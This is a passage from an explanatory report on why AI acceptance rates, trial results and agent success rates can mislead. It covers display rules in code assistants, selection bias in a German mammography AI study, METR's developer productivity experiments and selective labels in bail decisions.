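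The cancel rate leaves out suggestions that the programmer typed past, since typing past a suggestion is a weaker sign of annoyance than cancelling it. Figures from Ziegler and colleagues for 2,047 Copilot users over four weeks in early 2022 show that the choice of denominator matters a great deal.

| | Average per user |
|---|---|
| Moments when Copilot could have made a suggestion | 13,085 |
| Suggestions shown | 1,872 |
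| Suggestions accepted | 504 |
| Accepted and mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 |
| Accepted and entirely unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 |

Copilot users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw, but they accepted one at only 4% of the moments when Copilot could have made a suggestion. Of the suggestions shown, 13% were still in the code, unaltered, ten minutes later.

Survival of accepted code looks closer to a measure of accuracy than acceptance does, because programmers tend to remove code that turns out to be wrong, but they also change code for other reasons. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) found that developers abandoned 31% of AI completions within 15 minutes of accepting them, and mostly either kept a completion nearly whole or deleted it. Of the recorded edits, 56% changed what the code did and 14% improved its quality, for example by fixing a syntax error.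 A change in what the code does could mean that the suggestion was wrong, or that the programmer was building on a sound one.

Coding agents, which write whole features from an instruction, raise the same difficulty. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that users committed 59.4% of the code that agents wrote, meaning they saved it to the project's history. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the user leaves the writing to the agent, the share was 65.0%. The paper notes that the higher share could reflect better output or less scrutiny. In the formula, either a higher q or a higher b would produce it.

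Over longer periods, the result can depend on how researchers count. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code merged into open-source projects, comparing agents' lines with people's lines in the same projects. When each batch of merged code counted equally, people were about 17% less likely at any given time to modify a surviving agent line than a surviving human one (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) repeated such comparisons with different definitions. It found that code from human-supervised assistants lasted longer than human code, mostly because of Copilot, but the difference was not statistically significant under one definition. For the agent Devin, the data could reveal only a threefold or larger difference. Both studies include only merged code, so they leave out everything the projects'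 maintainers rejected.

### What predicts acceptance

If acceptance mainly reflected quality, accepted and rejected suggestions should differ measurably. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in about 66,000 decisions by 113 developers at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers and projects with a record of accepting many suggestions, and to follow longer gaps since the last suggestion. Differences in the measured features of the suggestions themselves, including length and similarity to the code above, were negligible at most.

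Developers accepted fewer suggestions in newer versions of the editor, even though those versions generally came with newer models. This result conflicts with the idea that better models get more acceptances. The company attributes the decline to its models having learned from older code and fitting updated software libraries less well.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether each suggestion would be accepted, using twelve features, none of which describes the suggestion itself. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the program was right 92.2% of the time. This accuracy is possible only if acceptance depended heavily on the developer, the project and the version used. The study did not measure correctness, so correctness may also have mattered. The researchers think the most important factor is whether a suggestion matches what the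 developer intends, which logs do not record.

Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing when the suggestion appears. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used sessions in which 21 programmers had reviewed 1,096 suggestions and labelled what they were doing when each appeared, such as checking the suggestion or thinking about something else. A model given only the code, the suggestion and the logged activity predicted acceptance correctly 61.9% of the time. Adding the labels raised this to 83.6%. A programmer who is busy thinking may dismiss a correct suggestion unread, which lowers a without changing q.

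#### Planted errors

Researchers can measure b directly by deliberately showing people wrong suggestions. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *To Tab or Not to Tab* with 55 students in a first-year Java course at Temple University. The students had an hour to solve a standard exercise with a tool called Clover, which suggested one line of code at a time. Occasionally, Clover suggested a line that worked against what the student was trying to do, such as counting down where the program needed to count up. Students, who had not been warned about these lines, failed an "attention check" if they accepted one.

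Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab also failed a larger share of the checks. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of students were identical. Part of this correlation is automatic, because accepting a planted error raises both rates. All the students had the same model and the same exercise, so the AI's quality is unlikely to explain much of the variation in their acceptance rates. A good part of it probably came from how carefully they read.

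In this one exercise, careful reading made little difference to the final program. The number of tests a student's program passed correlated only weakly with the Tab acceptance rate (−0.10) and the rate of failed checks (−0.17). The planted errors may have been easier or harder to notice than the mistakes a model makes by itself. Estimating q from the acceptance rate requires both a and b, and this experiment measured only b.

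As in the Nairobi trial, the acceptance rate depends on what counts as accepting. On average, a student accepted 18.4 suggestions without changing them, accepted and immediately edited 17.7, accepted and deleted 0.6, and ignored 36.3. Hutchison and colleagues counted the edited suggestions as rejections, for an overall acceptance rate of about 25%. Counting every press of Tab as an acceptance would give about 48% for the same students.

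### Display rules

A company can also raise the acceptance rate by changing its display rule, because suggestions that nobody sees drop out of the denominator.

There are good reasons to hold suggestions back. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues work out when showing one saves time. Suppose a programmer needs v seconds to read a suggestion, w seconds to write the code unaided and e seconds to tidy up an accepted suggestion, and accepts with probability p. Ignoring the time it takes to generate the suggestion, the expected time with it is v + pe + (1 − p)w, and without it the time is w. Showing the suggestion therefore saves time only if

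p > v / (w − e)

If a suggestion takes 3 seconds to read and 5 to tidy up once accepted, and writing the same thing by hand takes 20, the assistant should show the suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 20%.

The researchers tested a rule of this kind on logs from 535 Microsoft programmers who used Copilot. It could have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and programmers had in fact rejected 91.3% of those. Out of 1,000 suggestions, programmers had accepted 225. The rule would have hidden 529, including 46 that they accepted, and left 179 acceptances among the 471 still shown. The acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to 38% with the same model, while programmers accepted a fifth fewer suggestions. (The paper gives 45.6%, because its formula takes away about 10 acceptances per 1,000 instead of 46.)

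#### Cursor Tab

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, goes further and trains the model itself to stay silent. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a company post from September 2025, explain how they did this for Tab, the feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. In their simplified account, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

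0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.15 at a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 at a 10% chance, so the model does better to make the suggestion in the first case and stay silent in the second. A model that maximises this reward learns to make a suggestion only when it estimates the chance of acceptance at more than 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

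The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed if the two models had equal opportunities to make suggestions. For example, if the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and users would accept about 303.

Showing fewer suggestions could by itself account for nearly all of the increase. A filter that removed 21% of the suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, would raise the acceptance rate by 27% without improving a single suggestion. Real filters also hide some suggestions that people want, so Tab's remaining suggestions probably did get somewhat better. The post's figures aren't enough to separate the two effects. Either way, rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487 in this example, which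 helps anyone who finds them distracting.

The number of opportunities for a suggestion may change when some suggestions are withheld. When de Moor and colleagues tested a rule that blocked about 20% of requests for a suggestion, the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. People worked differently when they got fewer suggestions, which created more opportunities for suggestions.

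#### Copilot and JetBrains

GitHub has published similar figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature much like Cursor Tab. Each row compares a 2025 release with the model it replaced, in an experiment on live users. The last column multiplies the two changes.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
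| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The acceptance rate rose most after the November release and least after the April release, but the total number of accepted suggestions rose only after the April release. GitHub had deliberately made the May model show fewer suggestions after developers complained of too many. Developers also hid suggestions less often after every release, so the models that showed fewer suggestions may well have been more pleasant to use.

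In the JetBrains tests, the language model stayed the same and only the display rule changed. de Moor and colleagues gave some users a filter that hid suggestions they were unlikely to accept. The acceptance rate was 33% to 48% higher with the filter, depending on the programming language. The ratio of completed code, which is the share of code written by the AI, was 10% to 14% lower, but with at most 278 users per language, this drop could be due to chance. In the larger test, with about 3,500 users, the rule that blocked requests raised the acceptance rate by 2.7% and lowered the ratio of completed code by 2.4%. Both changes were statistically significant.

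### Does a higher acceptance rate mean a better model?

A rise in acceptance is not enough to show that the model improved. Among other things, the display rule must have stayed the same, and it changed in every test just described.

Comparing acceptance rates also requires suggestions of the same size. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a company could raise the rate by cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves in turn. Suppose users accept 30 of 100 suggestions. If they instead see halves, accept both halves of those 30 and reject the first half of the other 70, the rate rises from 30% to 46% (60 of 130), although they have accepted the same code.

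A model that chooses suggestions by their chance of acceptance may come to favour short ones without anyone intending it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues took 164 programming problems with known solutions and used a model trained on Copilot logs to predict the chance of acceptance for every possible opening stretch of each solution. When the program already contained some code, the stretch with the highest predicted acceptance was within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was just the first token, a fragment about the size of a word. They found no such preference when the program contained only a description of the task. GitHub acknowledges in *The road to better completions* (2025) that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions, and it now also tracks how many accepted characters stay in the code.

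The users and their work also have to be comparable. Among Copilot users in the United States, the acceptance rate was 21.2% in weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) reports a larger shift. The researchers added a filter that used signs such as typing speed to decide whether a code assistant at a Russian university should request a suggestion. The acceptance rate rose from 18.4% (427 of 2,319) to 34.2% (486 of 1,422), with no change to the language model.

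The filter can't explain the whole increase. It blocked 768 of the 2,190 requests in the second period. If developers had been as receptive as before, they would have accepted about 403 suggestions without the filter. Even if the filter had kept all 403, the acceptance rate would have been only 28% of the remaining 1,422. Something else almost certainly changed between the two periods, such as the developers' tasks or their familiarity with the tool. Only nine developers used it regularly, so a change in one or two people's habits could have had a large effect.

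A randomised comparison takes care of differences between users, but it does not hold a and b fixed, because a model can also change how people respond to its suggestions. Writing 1 for the old model and 2 for the new one, the change in the acceptance rate is

(q₂ − q₁)(a₁ − b₁) + q₂(a₂ − a₁) + (1 − q₂)(b₂ − b₁)

Only the first term comes from accuracy, and it is zero if users were accepting correct and wrong suggestions equally often. Assistant A's acceptance rate of 34% goes up to 38% if q rises from 0.6 to 0.7. It also goes up to 38% if q stays at 0.6 and b rises from 0.1 to 0.2, perhaps because the new suggestions look more polished or users have stopped reading closely. Accuracy among accepted suggestions rises to 92% in the first case and falls to 79% in the second.

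Even accurate acceptance data might not show which model helps people more. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 programmers, most of them students, solve short coding tasks either without AI or with one of several models, now long out of date. The acceptance rates below are for suggestions at the cursor, while the task times also include people who used the same family of models through a chat window.

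| | Acceptance rate | Time per task, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 10 seconds slower |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 64 seconds faster |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 78 seconds faster |

Programmers accepted a smaller share of suggestions from CodeLlama-34b than from CodeLlama-7b, although CodeLlama-34b is the larger and stronger model. More than half of the comments on it complained that it ignored the task's context. The difference in acceptance rate between the two models is not statistically significant, and neither is CodeLlama-34b's time saving compared with no AI, so the reversal may not be real. How often accepted suggestions stayed in the code matched the time savings better than the acceptance rate did. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b stayed in the code more often than those from CodeLlama-7b.

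### The case for the acceptance rate

The best evidence for using the acceptance rate comes from Ziegler and colleagues, who compared users' logs with their answers to a productivity survey. Of the measures they tried, the acceptance rate had the highest correlation with how productive people felt, at 0.24. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation with how productive people felt, though the researchers had expected persistence to do better. Their explanation is that a suggestion someone reworks can be worth more than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. If they are right, q as defined here misses part of what makes a suggestion useful.

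A correlation of 0.24 means that acceptance rates account for about 6% of the variation in the survey answers. GitHub invited 17,420 people to take the survey and could match 2,047 responses to logs. Those who responded had slightly higher acceptance rates than users in general. Because the correlation is between different people, it doesn't show that the same person would get more done if a company pushed their acceptance rate up.

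Developers can also misjudge their own productivity. de Moor and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which experienced developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the finding is still a reason to compare developers' impressions with measured times.

Ziegler and colleagues consider the acceptance rate useful for comparing small changes to a model, but less valid when the way the tool operates has changed significantly. They do not recommend it as the only criterion. Their view seems about right, since most of the premises above hold when a company makes a small change to the model, keeps the same display rule and assigns users at random.

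Users may also have good reason to care more about accuracy among accepted suggestions than about q. A programmer who can dismiss a bad suggestion at a glance loses little by seeing it, and only accepted suggestions end up in the program. For assistant A, 88% of those are correct. This figure leaves out the time users spend reading the 66 suggestions they reject, and the 30 correct ones among them that they could have used. It also depends on someone continuing to reject the bad suggestions. If a company let assistant A edit code without asking because of that 88%, only 60% of its edits would be correct.

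## When people choose which cases to give to the AI

An acceptance rate covers only the recommendations that somebody saw, but people often decide first whether to give the AI the case at all. Clinicians at Penda Health made this choice when they had to press a button to get advice, programmers make it when they hand a task to a coding agent, and drivers make it when they switch on automated steering on one road but not another. Selection into use occurs when the cases people give to an AI differ systematically from those they handle without it.

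When people choose which cases to give to the AI, comparing those cases with the rest can make the AI look better or worse than it is. Suppose radiologists read 2,000 scans, half of them easy and half hard. Without AI, they would judge 95% of the easy scans and 75% of the hard ones correctly. The AI raises both figures by three percentage points. If the radiologists use it only on the 1,000 hard scans, they judge 78% of those correctly and 95% of the easy ones, so the AI appears to lower accuracy by 17 points. If they use it only on the easy scans, the figures are 98% for the easy scans and 75% for the hard ones, so it appears to raise accuracy by 23 points.

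| Scans read with AI | Correct with AI | Correct without AI | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy, 200 hard | 94% | 79% | +15 points |
| 200 easy, 800 hard | 82% | 91% | −9 points |

The AI is equally helpful in both rows. The analyst goes wrong because the comparison mixes two quantities:

observed difference = effect of the AI on the cases that got it + baseline difference

The baseline difference is how much better the AI-assisted cases would have gone than the other cases if nobody had used AI. It is 12 points when the radiologists use the AI mostly on easy scans and −12 points when they use it mostly on hard ones.

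People may also pick the cases where they expect the AI to help most. An analyst could then measure the AI's effect on those cases perfectly and still overestimate its effect on the rest.

### Mammograms and a change of software

Selection into use affected a large German study of breast screening during data collection. In the German programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's X-rays. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

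*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists chose, for each examination, whether to use their existing software or a viewer with AI made by the Berlin company Vara. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists submitted the report in the AI viewer. This put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists had used the AI viewer.

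The AI tagged examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist when it classified them as unsuspicious with high confidence. It also had a "safety net" alert. If a radiologist using the AI viewer judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the alert marked the region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

In feedback sessions, the researchers learned that some radiologists, for practical reasons, read all the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest. The AI viewer had a tab that showed the normal examinations one after another, so they were quick to read. But for much of the study it lacked synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four images at once and helps with suspicious cases. Suspicious cases also tend to go to a consensus conference, where radiologists could not easily display each other's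 marks if they had used different software.

As a result, 59.4% of the examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Cancer was about 80 times as common among the untagged examinations, so the control group started with more cancers to find. The researchers had not anticipated this selection bias, which they describe as severe, and they replaced their original analysis plan with one that adjusts for it.

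| | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

Before adjustment, radiologists with the AI found 8% more cancers and recalled 16% more women. After adjustment, they found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled 2.5% fewer women, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had decided to call the AI noninferior on recalls, meaning not unacceptably worse, if it raised them by at most 10%. The AI passes this test only after adjustment, so the finding of noninferiority depends on whether the adjustment is right.

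#### How the adjustment works

The researchers first estimated a propensity score for every examination, which is the probability that it would end up in the AI group given what is recorded about it. They based the score on which set of radiologists read the examination and whether the AI had tagged it normal. Ideally, they would have adjusted for whether the woman had cancer, but that isn't known for every woman, so the tag serves as a stand-in. The tag also prompted radiologists to switch.

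They then applied overlap weights. If the propensity score is e, an examination in the AI group gets a weight of 1 − e and one in the control group gets e. Examinations that went against the radiologists' usual habit therefore count for more.

Two hypothetical radiologists read 20,000 examinations, half of them tagged normal. They use the AI viewer for 80% of the tagged examinations and 40% of the untagged ones. For simplicity, assume the tagged examinations contain no cancers. In the untagged ones, they find 15 cancers per 1,000 with the AI and 12 per 1,000 without.

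| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged examinations | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Untagged examinations | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Cancers found | 60 | 72 |
| **Cancers per 1,000, raw** | **5.0** | **9.0** |
| Weight of each tagged examination | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weight of each untagged examination | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Tagged examinations after weighting | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Untagged examinations after weighting | 2,400 | 2,400 |
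| Cancers after weighting | 36 | 28.8 |
| **Cancers per 1,000, weighted** | **9.0** | **7.2** |

The raw rates make the AI look harmful. After weighting, both groups contain the same mix of examinations, and the AI group's rate is 25% higher, which is the true effect in this example.

Overlap weights also keep extreme cases from dominating. Some sets of radiologists in PRAIM used the AI viewer for almost every examination, and others rarely used it. If a pair uses it 99% of the time, each of their AI examinations gets a weight of 0.01. Inverse propensity weighting, a common alternative, would give each of their few control examinations a weight of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. However, the overlap-weighted result mainly describes radiologists who used both kinds of software, and provides little information about those who had almost fully switched to the AI.

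#### Why the recall rates swapped places

The radiologists' habit of reading normal examinations in the AI viewer can explain why adjustment made the AI look better at finding cancer, but not the change in recalls. The published counts are detailed enough to adjust for the tag alone, by giving both groups the study's overall mix of 56.7% tagged and 43.3% untagged examinations. This yields 6.9 cancers per 1,000 with the AI and 5.6 without it, close to the full adjustment. But it yields 46.6 recalls per 1,000 with the AI and 36.4 without it, a wider gap than in the raw figures.

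The reversal must therefore come from the adjustment for who read the examination. Suppose one pair of radiologists recalls 60 women per 1,000 and uses the AI viewer for 80% of examinations, while another pair recalls 30 per 1,000 and uses it for 20%. If both pairs read the same number of examinations, the AI group has 54 recalls per 1,000 and the control group has 36, even if the AI doesn't change any radiologist's decisions. In PRAIM, the adjustment lowered the AI group's recall rate by seven per 1,000 and left the control group's almost unchanged. This suggests that some of the heaviest users of the AI recalled many women, and that the weighting largely removed these users from the comparison. It is hard to tell from these data whether they recalled so many because of the AI or had always done so, since they read few examinations without it.

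#### How far to trust the result

The researchers compared methods in a simulation and chose the only one that gave unbiased results and had enough statistical power. The 17.6% figure did not change when they also adjusted for the woman's age, breast density, screening round and whether a supervisor was involved. Adjusting for each radiologist instead of each set of radiologists gave 19.0%.

As a further check, Eisemann and colleagues replaced the AI with a placebo that could not affect cancer detection, while keeping the radiologists' reading behaviour in the model. A method that removes the bias should then show no effect. The estimate was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. They take this to indicate that no confounding remains, but the check cannot establish that. The interval is wide enough to include a bias more than half the size of the effect estimated for the AI. The check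 also kept the model's assumptions, so it tests whether the weighting removes the habit the researchers knew about, and would not detect a reason for switching that they had left out.

Even a fairly uncommon confounder of this kind, if unmeasured, could explain the adjusted effect of one extra detected cancer per 1,000 women. The AI group would only need to contain, after adjustment, one more detectable cancer per 1,000 than the control group. This could happen if radiologists submitted their reports in the AI viewer when an untagged examination made them uneasy. The opposite is also plausible. A radiologist might open an untagged examination in the AI viewer, notice a suspicious shadow and switch to other software to zoom in. If the shadow was a cancer, this would move it into the control group and make the AI look worse.

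The tag is also a crude measure, because an untagged examination can be anything from slightly unclear to highly suspicious. Among untagged examinations, the AI rated 3.7% highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. This small imbalance favours the AI group, unless the adjustment for radiologists corrects for it. The control group also had some exposure to AI, because radiologists who switched software after looking at the worklist already knew which examinations the AI had not cleared.

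Other evidence makes a real effect more likely. Radiologists who had judged an examination unsuspicious changed their minds after 1,077 safety-net alerts, and doctors then diagnosed 204 cancers among these women. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. This figure does not depend on a comparison with the control group. However, the other radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway, and nobody yet knows how many of the alerts that radiologists rejected were right. Eisemann and colleagues also cite MASAI, a randomised trial of a different AI screening procedure, which found 20% more cancers with AI (95% confidence interval 0% to 50%).

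At least one of the study's authors works for Vara, which sells the AI. This conflict of interest matters more than usual because the researchers changed the analysis plan during the study, although they had a good reason and have published their data and code. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive, so finding more of them is not purely a benefit.

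### Developers who would not work without AI

When an experiment randomly assigns which cases use AI, people can't choose where to use it among those cases. But they can still choose which cases to enter into the experiment. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found this when it tried to repeat a study of software developers.

In the original study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they knew well. Developers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because they listed the tasks before this random assignment, the tasks in the two conditions differed only by chance.

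Developers could still leave the AI alone on tasks where they were allowed to use it. This does not bias the result, because the experiment compared all the tasks where AI was allowed with all the tasks where it was not. It measured the effect of having AI available, including any bad decisions about when to use it:

change in task time = average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed − 1

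Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, developers took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). In this evaluation, which de Moor and colleagues cite, the developers had forecast a 24% decrease in completion time, and they still believed afterwards that AI had made them faster.

Most of the developers used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best models. The study also had only 16 developers, so its result was less certain than its confidence interval might suggest. The reanalysis *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* allowed the effect to vary between studies as much as it does in medical and economic trials, and estimated a 66% to 79% probability of a slowdown.

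METR started a new experiment with newer tools in August 2025, in which 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider its results unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| | Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
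| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, so the data alone are compatible with no speed-up. But METR (2026) also found that 30% to 50% of the developers kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Other developers declined to take part.

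#### What withheld tasks do to the estimate

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks. Eighty of them take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it. The other 20 suit the AI unusually well, and take 6 hours each without it and 1.2 hours with it.

| Tasks the developer submits | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 280 | 176 | −37% |
| All but 10 of those that suit the AI | 220 | 164 | −25% |
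| None of those that suit the AI | 160 | 152 | −5% |

A perfectly randomised experiment would give the right answer for the submitted tasks in every row, but only the top row's answer describes the developer's work. METR points out that the selection seems to affect a minority of tasks, which limits the bias. But the bias may still be large. In this example, the tasks that suit the AI are a fifth of the total but account for 43% of the hours the work would take without AI.

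This reasoning holds only if AI helps more with the withheld tasks than with the others. Developers chose which tasks to withhold based on how much they expected AI to help, and such expectations had been badly wrong in early 2025. But people can misjudge the average benefit and still have a fair idea of which tasks benefit most. It would be surprising if the tasks that developers refused to do by hand gained less from AI than the rest, so the estimates are probably too pessimistic.

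Some tasks also dropped out after the coin flip. Developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the remaining tasks without AI are unusually short, which again makes AI look less useful.

It is harder to tell which way other problems bias the results. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and had trouble reporting how much time the original task had taken. Counting the whole wait would make AI look slower than it was. Some developers also wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the finished work was not always comparable.

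#### The pay cut

METR had meanwhile cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. A developer who would accept ten tedious hours of work for $1,500 might refuse them for $500, even if AI had not improved. Some of the increase in refusals may therefore reflect the lower pay rather than developers valuing AI more. METR believes, based on interviews and surveys, that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the increase, but the experiment did not vary pay separately.

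The pay cut also weakens comparisons with the original study. The returning developers' result was −18%, compared with +19% before, but only 10 of the original 16 came back, and they may have chosen their tasks differently at the lower rate. People who accept $50 an hour may have more free time or may like working without AI, and it is unclear whether AI would help them more or less than those who declined. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

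#### When AI changes what people work on

Even a complete list of tasks might not show how much AI helps, because people take on different work once they have it. In its May 2026 note *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the gain in value, and warns that they can differ substantially.

Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week, and AI makes the usual work 1.25 times as fast and cuts the time to build a dashboard from 10 hours to 1. The developer never used to build dashboards, because each is worth only as much as 3 hours of usual work done without AI. Now the developer builds five a week and spends the other 35 hours on the usual work. Doing all of this without AI would take about 94 hours, so AI makes the new mix of work 2.3 times as fast. But the week's output is worth about 59 hours of usual work done without AI, or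 1.5 times as much as before. An experiment that asks developers to submit whatever they are working on now would find a speedup closer to 2.3, while one that uses their old task list would find 1.25.

METR has since piloted a design in which participants don't choose their task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), they all tried to make the same model-training script run faster, with up to eight hours of active human time. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Since everyone had an AI, nobody had a reason to refuse the tedium of working without one. But the pilot compares two models rather than AI with no AI, and the single task the researchers chose may suit one model better than developers' ordinary work would.

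### Success rates on tasks that people hand over

AI companies increasingly publish figures from everyday use, where nobody assigns the tasks at random. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, estimates how often coding agents succeed at work that the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

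| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI grouped tasks by estimated length but did not hold the task mix fixed. It cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the figures do not isolate the agents' capability. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

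The choice of task could matter a lot, because success varied widely by task. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI estimated success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers handed over only these two kinds of task, and monitoring went from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents stayed the same.

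There is some evidence of such a shift. An earlier report in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that monitoring was among the agent uses that had grown most noticeably since January. But it also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. People outside the company's research teams have become more ambitious too. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users who gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold in about half a year.

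The true improvement could therefore be smaller or larger than the doubling from 23% to 46%. If people always delegated the hardest tasks that they thought had an even chance of success, the success rate would stay near 50% however good the agents became. Grouping tasks by length only partly solves this problem, since two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

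The September report describes further selection after a task has been handed over. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, but only on tasks for which it could find an outcome, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones. Agents may do better or worse on work whose outcome is hard to find. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. A success rate "without human help" depends partly on how long researchers wait before stepping in, because someone who steps in early never learns whether the agent would have succeeded alone. OpenAI updated its methods before the November report, so some of these details may not apply to the newer figures.

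OpenAI could remove part of the uncertainty by publishing success rates for each kind of task in both months and weighting October's rates by March's mix of tasks. The same calculation gave both groups of mammograms the same share of normal tags. It would not correct for changes in difficulty within each kind of task. Running the October agents on saved tasks from March would correct for that as well, provided the agents had the same files and tools.

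According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Because the percentage is of all the company's research work, not just delegated tasks, staff cannot raise it by keeping difficult tasks away from the AI, but they can raise it by delegating more, even if the AI has not improved.

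## When outcomes are recorded for only some decisions

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court, so the court has outcomes only for the people it released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave this situation its name. Labels are the true outcomes analysts use to score a model, and they are selective when they exist only for cases that received a particular decision.

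Lending has the same problem. D'Amour encountered it while advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether machine learning could improve on its loan officers' decisions. If an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment record who was right. If an officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no loan and so no record. The company could therefore find out whether a stricter AI would avoid bad loans, but not whether a more lenient one would find good borrowers among the applicants its officers had turned away.

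### Testing a model on released defendants

Suppose 1,000 defendants look the same in the court's data, and a model gives each a 10% chance of missing court. The judge also notices something the data omit, such as whether a relative has come to the hearing to vouch for the defendant.

| | Defendants | Would miss court if released | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
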